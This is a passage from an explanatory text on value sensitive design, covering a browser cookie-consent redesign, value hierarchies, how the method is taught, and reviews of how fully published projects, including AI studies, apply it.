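| Agreement | A reasonably clear chance to accept or decline, and to withdraw later | The user can delete the cookie and refuse it in future |

The team then used these criteria to judge how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, the two main browsers of the time, had changed from 1995 to 1999. Both had improved by making cookies more visible, adding options for refusing them, and letting users look at their contents. But they still gave users no information about the good or harm a particular cookie might do, which users needed in order to decide whether to accept it. In Internet Explorer, users had to decline third-party cookies (those set by a site other than the one they are visiting) one at a time. Neither browser alerted users when a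 site was about to use a cookie it had already stored, or explained the purpose. In 1999, as in 1995, the default setting was to accept every cookie without notifying the user, so beginners who didn't know that cookies existed had no reason to look for the options, however good those were.

These findings guided the proactive part of the work, a redesign of Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. The team added three mechanisms:

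- **Peripheral awareness:** whenever a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest.
- **Just-in-time information:** users could find out about a particular cookie, or about cookies in general, at the moment they wanted to know.
- **Just-in-time management:** clicking on an entry in the sidebar opened a tool for dealing with that cookie.

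The team tested these mechanisms on users while building them. Early versions supported informed consent but were disruptive to use, and the tests led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. A browser should meet the other five without unduly diverting people from what they are doing. If it keeps asking about trivial cookies, users may stop paying attention before an important one appears. If the questions become intolerable, users will accept or decline everything by rote, as many people now do with cookie banners.

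The sixth criterion makes this a case of iteration and not just of user testing. Any software team might make an interface less intrusive after finding that it annoys users, but Friedman and colleagues also went back and changed their definition of informed consent, because the tests had shown that people can stop giving real consent when a system asks for it too often. A browser that explained every cookie clearly and waited for an answer could have scored very well under the original five criteria, but it fails under the revised definition. The new criterion also applies to designs the team had already judged, and gives another reason to object to Internet Explorer's one-at-a-time treatment of third-party cookies.

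The chapter gives no figures for the user tests, so a reader can't tell how well the finished browser informed people. But this case demonstrates the method more clearly than the other founding cases, because a reader can identify exactly which sentence in the definition changed and why.

### From a value to a requirement

The chapter never explains how the browser team got from its criteria to the sidebar. "Disclosure" doesn't specify red and green entries at the edge of a window. Someone had to think of that, and a different team with the same criteria might have built a monthly report. In 2017, Friedman and colleagues listed how to translate values into technical decisions among the questions designers are likely to face. Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026), in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*, repeat others' criticism that the method includes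 no concrete procedure for turning values into design requirements.

As a remedy, they point to the value hierarchy, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel introduced in 2013. From top to bottom, its three levels are a value, norms (goals or constraints that the technology should satisfy), and requirements specific enough to build and check. A team designing something new can start from a value and make each level more specific. It can also start from the features of an existing product and ask what each is for, to find out which values they serve.

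Gammon and colleagues built a hierarchy for the office display with productivity at the top. The productivity rows below simplify that hierarchy, and the privacy rows apply the same technique to the concerns of the people in the plaza.

| Value | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Give workers fresh air | The window opens |
| Productivity | Give workers a view of nature | If the window is not real, the display looks realistic |
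| Privacy | Keep passers-by anonymous | The display blurs faces |
| Privacy | Let passers-by know about the camera | A large sign stands in the plaza |

Gammon and colleagues point out that the first requirement rules out the display, since nobody can open a plasma screen that covers a window. The clash arises within a single value, so a team that looked only for conflicts between values might miss it. The norm suggests a solution, because the window was supposed to open to provide fresh air, and a ventilation system can supply that.

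Realism and blurred faces also conflict, and this time the conflict is between two values. Going up a level helps again, because it shows that workers need to see nature. The fountain, trees and sky can therefore stay sharp while the faces are blurred. The team could also point the camera higher. Without the middle level, the designers might argue about how much to blur the whole picture, and settle on a view that pleases nobody and still lets a stalker recognise someone by their coat.

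The criticism is right about the 2006 chapter, and van de Poel's hierarchy answers part of it. A team using it has to write down the steps between a value and a feature, so other people can challenge them, but the team must still come up with those steps itself. Two teams could start from privacy, write different norms and build different displays, and the hierarchy would not show which was better. In the browser project, the criteria for informed consent already served as norms, and the team still had to invent the sidebar.

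Each link in a hierarchy is also a claim that may be wrong. The plasma screen met the requirement for a realistic view about as well as the technology at the time allowed, yet it benefited people's heart rates no more than a curtain did. An engineer checking the screen against its list of requirements would have approved it.

An off switch can fail in the same way. Friedman and colleagues recommend that people be able to turn off any protocol that releases information, and be confident that it is off. In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Jancke and colleagues connected three workplace kitchens by video. The researchers added an off switch, but roughly 20 per cent of the people there kept voicing privacy concerns for as long as the system ran. A switch lets people stop the camera, but someone who has just walked in may not be able to see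 whether it is off. A shutter over the lens would probably make this clearer than a software setting.

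## How the method has been taught and how fully it is followed

Turning a value into a requirement takes practice, which students can get in a university course. Gammon and colleagues, who teach engineering and design students in Europe and the United States, advise teachers to cover only parts of the method, because most courses don't have room for all of it. They think even trying part of it is worthwhile, since many of these students see technology as neutral.

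### In the classroom

Students often find talk of values vague, so Gammon and colleagues begin with a concrete technology and ask how it affects people. Their running example is the office display. Students list its stakeholders in a table like the one below, using their own knowledge, published research and perhaps a few short interviews.

| Stakeholder | Type | Key values | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
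| Office employees | Direct | Productivity, health | Connection, comfort at work | Unease, distraction |
| People crossing the plaza | Indirect | Privacy, safety, autonomy | Witnesses if there is an incident | Loss of anonymity, feeling watched, lack of consent |
| Research team | Indirect | Ethical research, responsibility, reflection | Data, better understanding of values in technology | Having to probe sensitive subjects |

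Designers don't usually list themselves as stakeholders, and the last row makes students think about what they themselves want from the project. The class then compares tables. Two groups working on the same display will probably produce different lists, which quickly shows students how much a list depends on who draws it up. Next, students choose a value from the table and build a value hierarchy for it. Building even a rough one requires them to decide what a word like "productivity" would mean for a particular screen.

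Students use the Envisioning Cards, a set of 32 that Friedman and Hendry published in 2012, to think beyond the immediate user. The cards cover stakeholders, time, values and how widely a technology might spread. "The Long Now" prompts designers to imagine people who grow up with the technology, and to sketch how it and its stakeholders change at five-year intervals. For the office display, a student might sketch workers who enjoy the novelty at first and then, ten years later, an employer who has stopped giving offices windows. Another card, "Choosing Not to Use", is about who can opt out. An office worker can switch off the screen, but someone crossing the plaza may not know the screen exists.

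Empirical work is the hardest part to do in class, because students can rarely watch a design in use or survey the people it affects. The original office display study needed a specially equipped room and hundreds of passers-by. Gammon and colleagues suggest substitutes from their own institutions, such as online testimonials about healthcare technologies and Amazon reviews of voice assistants. These give students real opinions to analyse, but mostly from direct stakeholders, since someone like a guest whose conversation the voice assistant picks up is unlikely to write a review.

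The most extensive teaching material comes from VASE (Value Sensitive Design in Higher Education), an EU-funded project run by universities in Malmö, Aarhus and Eindhoven. It offers 28 teaching activities and 12 assessment activities. *The VASE pedagogical framework* sorts the skills students should acquire into three groups: ethics and values, designers and stakeholders, and technology and design.

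Assessment is difficult because a student can define privacy correctly and still ignore it when designing something. Gammon and colleagues therefore match four kinds of VASE assessment to the exercises. For summative assessment, at the end of a course, students can analyse a scenario about a product's long-term effects, including uses its designers never intended, and suggest how to reduce the harm. For formative assessment, earlier in the course, they write a report about value tensions, which lets the teacher see what they haven't yet understood. For ipsative assessment, which compares students with their earlier selves, a group records a video about how the stakeholder analysis changed their view of a designer's responsibilities. Authentic assessment imitates professional practice and ideally involves outside stakeholders. If none are available, students can take the role of designers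 and give feedback on one another's stakeholder analyses.

Gammon and colleagues report no measured effect on students. They rely on their experience as teachers, in which students often come to see technologies, and their own part in creating them, in new ways. The video would be weak evidence of this, because students who have to explain how their views changed have a reason to say they did. Showing an effect would require something like a comparison with students who took a different ethics course, preferably on a design task that didn't mention values. Barendregt's *VASE Report 2* evaluates pilot tests of the VASE teaching and assessment activities.

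Graduates may also join teams that have never heard of the method. A company could develop the same office display purely for profit, and an engineer who wanted to interview people in the plaza would have to persuade colleagues to spend time on it. Gammon and colleagues suggest practising this through role play and teaching students to look for allies within an organisation. Aldewereld and Mioch (2021), in *Values in Design Methodologies for AI*, looked for value sensitive design in the methodologies that practitioners use and found only limited application, though they saw some progress in the preceding few years.

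### What published projects do

Researchers have looked more closely at academic projects. For *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (2018), Winkler and Spiekermann searched four online libraries and the founders' laboratory website for papers from 1996 to 2016. Of the 219 papers they could read, 106 belonged to related fields and used none of the three investigations. The other 113 engaged with the method, but 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed individual techniques and 11 proposed extensions. The remaining 17 developed a technology using all three investigations, including the browser project, the study of parental monitoring and the software company's shared store of knowledge.

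Sixteen of the 17 projects began with conceptual work. The exception, a study of why people contribute to Wikipedia, began with empirical work. After the conceptual work, nine projects moved to empirical work and seven went straight to technical work. Only four reported any iteration, which Winkler and Spiekermann call "alarming" because they think iteration holds the three investigations together.

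They also found that many projects did not explain how they reached their results. Only three described a specific or reproducible way of finding stakeholders: one team brainstormed, another combined a literature review with interviews, and the third worked from people's roles in relation to the system. Eleven reported their empirical methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Seven teams recognised that values might conflict, but only one used a structured method, value dams and flows, to deal with this. Eleven projects took their technical features from existing technology, such as encryption for security, and relied mostly on what their authors already knew.

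In 2023, Gerdes and Frandsen reviewed almost three decades of the literature and asked in their subtitle what had happened to the technical investigations. Cociancig and Heuer cite the review for the finding that researchers often neglect this part of the method. Winkler and Spiekermann's figures fit that finding, since more than half of the 113 papers stopped at analysing values.

Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied the method to AI. Of these, 34 included conceptual work, 21 included all three investigations and one reported iteration. They write in their discussion that "almost all" the studies used all three, but 21 out of 37 is 57 per cent. They found no general neglect of technical work, although descriptions of it were often as vague as "prototype developments". Teams used much the same procedure whatever kind of AI they were studying, from chatbots to military drones.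 Autonomy came up in 17 studies and privacy in 15, but universal usability, one of the thirteen values in the 2006 chapter, came up in none.

The share of papers with all three investigations is 15 per cent in the older review and 57 per cent in the newer one, but the reviews' selection rules make these figures useless for judging whether researchers now apply the method more fully.

| | Winkler and Spiekermann | Cociancig and Heuer |
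|---|---|---|
| Publications searched | 1996–2016, any technology | 2000–2024, AI only |
| Condition for detailed analysis | Developed a technology with all three investigations | Applied at least one investigation, without altering the method |
| Studies analysed in detail | 17 | 37 |
| Studies with all three investigations | 17, by selection | 21 |
| Studies reporting iteration | 4 | 1 |

The 113 papers Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed include many that only discuss values or techniques. Cociancig and Heuer excluded 155 papers for applying none of the investigations, and others for adapting the method. The iteration figures aren't directly comparable either, because a study with only one investigation has no other to return to. The two reviews also overlap, since both include Cummings's 2006 study of an interface for supervising missiles.

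In *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh (2025) looked for elements of the method in healthcare studies, whether or not the researchers mentioned it by name. They narrowed 819 articles to nine, of which six identified values and two went as far as prototyping. Most of the nine dealt with individual or professional values, such as trust and autonomy, and few considered fairness across society or the well-being of hospital staff. Nine studies are too few to describe the field, but they suggest that researchers who work with stakeholders without using the method's name leave similar gaps.

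### What the reviewers could not see

Reviewers can count only what papers report. A team may have revised its definition of a value but described only the final version, because journals have word limits and a tidy sequence is easier to read. The figures of four out of 17 and one out of 37 are therefore minimums.

Deciding what counts as iteration also takes judgement. Cociancig and Heuer count one study that reported it, yet they describe several that refined their prototypes after feedback from users or designers. These statements are compatible if iteration means returning to an earlier investigation, as the browser team did when it added a criterion to its definition of informed consent, but the count is too low if improving a prototype is enough.

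The order of the investigations is no easier to code. Winkler and Spiekermann list the browser project as conceptual, then empirical, then technical, but in the founding chapter the technical analysis of existing browsers comes before the user tests. The reviewers coded a 2002 paper on the project, not the 2006 chapter, which may explain the difference. Cociancig and Heuer, in outlining how a team might design a psychotherapy chatbot, put interviews with users in the conceptual investigation, although these would count as empirical under the founding chapter's definition. Small differences in these counts mean little if specialists disagree about where an interview belongs.

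### An AI project that changed its aim

A single paper may also report only part of a project, as in recent work on political campaigning in Indonesia. Campaigns can use AI to infer voters' preferences from social media and send each person a different message. In an earlier conceptual study of democracy and privacy, Auliya and colleagues proposed a defence based on adversarial machine learning, which makes small, deliberate changes to data so that an AI system misreads it. Artists already use one such tool, Glaze, to stop image generators from copying their style. A similar tool could alter a voter's social media data so that a campaign's system would infer the wrong preferences.

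For the empirical investigation in *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, Auliya, Kudina and colleagues (2026) interviewed twenty citizens and four political actors about Indonesia's 2024 elections. They had expected that a privacy tool might be enough to help people make considered voting decisions. The interviews persuaded them that privacy was only one of several conditions, along with self-reflection, education, access to diverse information, critical thinking and openness to others. This makes sense, because a voter whom no campaign can profile may still hear only one side of an argument. Auliya and colleagues used a value hierarchy to turn these conditions into principles for designing future tools.

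They have not yet built such a tool, and 24 interviews in one country can't establish what voters elsewhere need. But they learned that their original idea was too narrow, and they learned it before anyone had spent money on the software. Winkler and Spiekermann's rule would exclude this paper because it has no technical investigation. Cociancig and Heuer could include it, but as a purely empirical study, because the conceptual study was published separately. Neither classification would show that the interviews had changed the project's aim.

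A count can also miss weaknesses in a paper that covers all three investigations. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve model cards, the documents that describe an AI model's intended uses, performance and limitations. They first did empirical work, examining 240 popular AI projects and observing how people work with the documentation. They then derived some design constraints from existing guidelines and built a template that arranges 217 items of information in eight modules. The template is concrete and usable, but its scores are based partly on how often popular projects report each item, even though the paper complains that developers report too much about performance and too little about risk. This could reproduce the imbalance they wanted to correct, because common practice doesn't show what developers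 ought to disclose.

### Flexibility and guidance

In the AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, researchers complained that the method doesn't tell them where to start, how to identify stakeholders or how to turn their findings into requirements. According to *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026), the lack of guidance matters morally because unchecked intuitions about whom to include have done severe harm, often to already marginalised communities. Winkler and Spiekermann want experienced practitioners to publish more examples of good practice, detailed enough for newcomers to follow. For teams without time to iterate, they recommend finishing the empirical work before starting the technical work.

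The method's developers reply that they intend people to adapt it. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues write that a team should be faithful to the theory through "genuine engagement" rather than "some kind of easily recognized conformance". They expect an expert to use a technique differently from a novice. Their motto is "progress, not perfection". Engineers already accept this standard for reliability and efficiency, where nobody demands a flawless system but a designer who ignores the issue is negligent. The survey also helps newcomers by describing 14 methods and giving advice on using them.

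Some researchers have made good use of this freedom. In *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology*, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2025) state that they did only a conceptual investigation. They produced three values (personalisation, empowerment and autonomy) with five norms for each, and left the detailed requirements to whoever designs a particular product. *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?* (2026) adapts the three investigations to start from a tradition in virtue ethics. The researchers drew up seven design patterns for chatbots, narrowed them to five and interviewed technology researchers and practitioners to evaluate them. The interviewees needed a technical background to judge the patterns, so the findings don't show what ordinary users would think.

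The developers' reply is convincing on some points. A team can legitimately start with interviews, or do a partial study if the team doesn't present it as complete. But adaptability doesn't excuse a failure to explain how a team chose its stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues ask for reasons for including some groups and leaving out others, and the projects in Winkler and Spiekermann's review mostly fall short of that standard. The developers also define the method as iterative. A team that found no reason to revise anything could say so in a sentence, so that readers know it considered the question.

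Flexibility also suits experts better than beginners. Friedman and colleagues describe using a method as a skill that people have to learn. A graduate whose course covered only stakeholder tables and Envisioning Cards has had little practice in empirical investigations, so she would need much more specific instructions than those researchers would before interviewing twenty voters.
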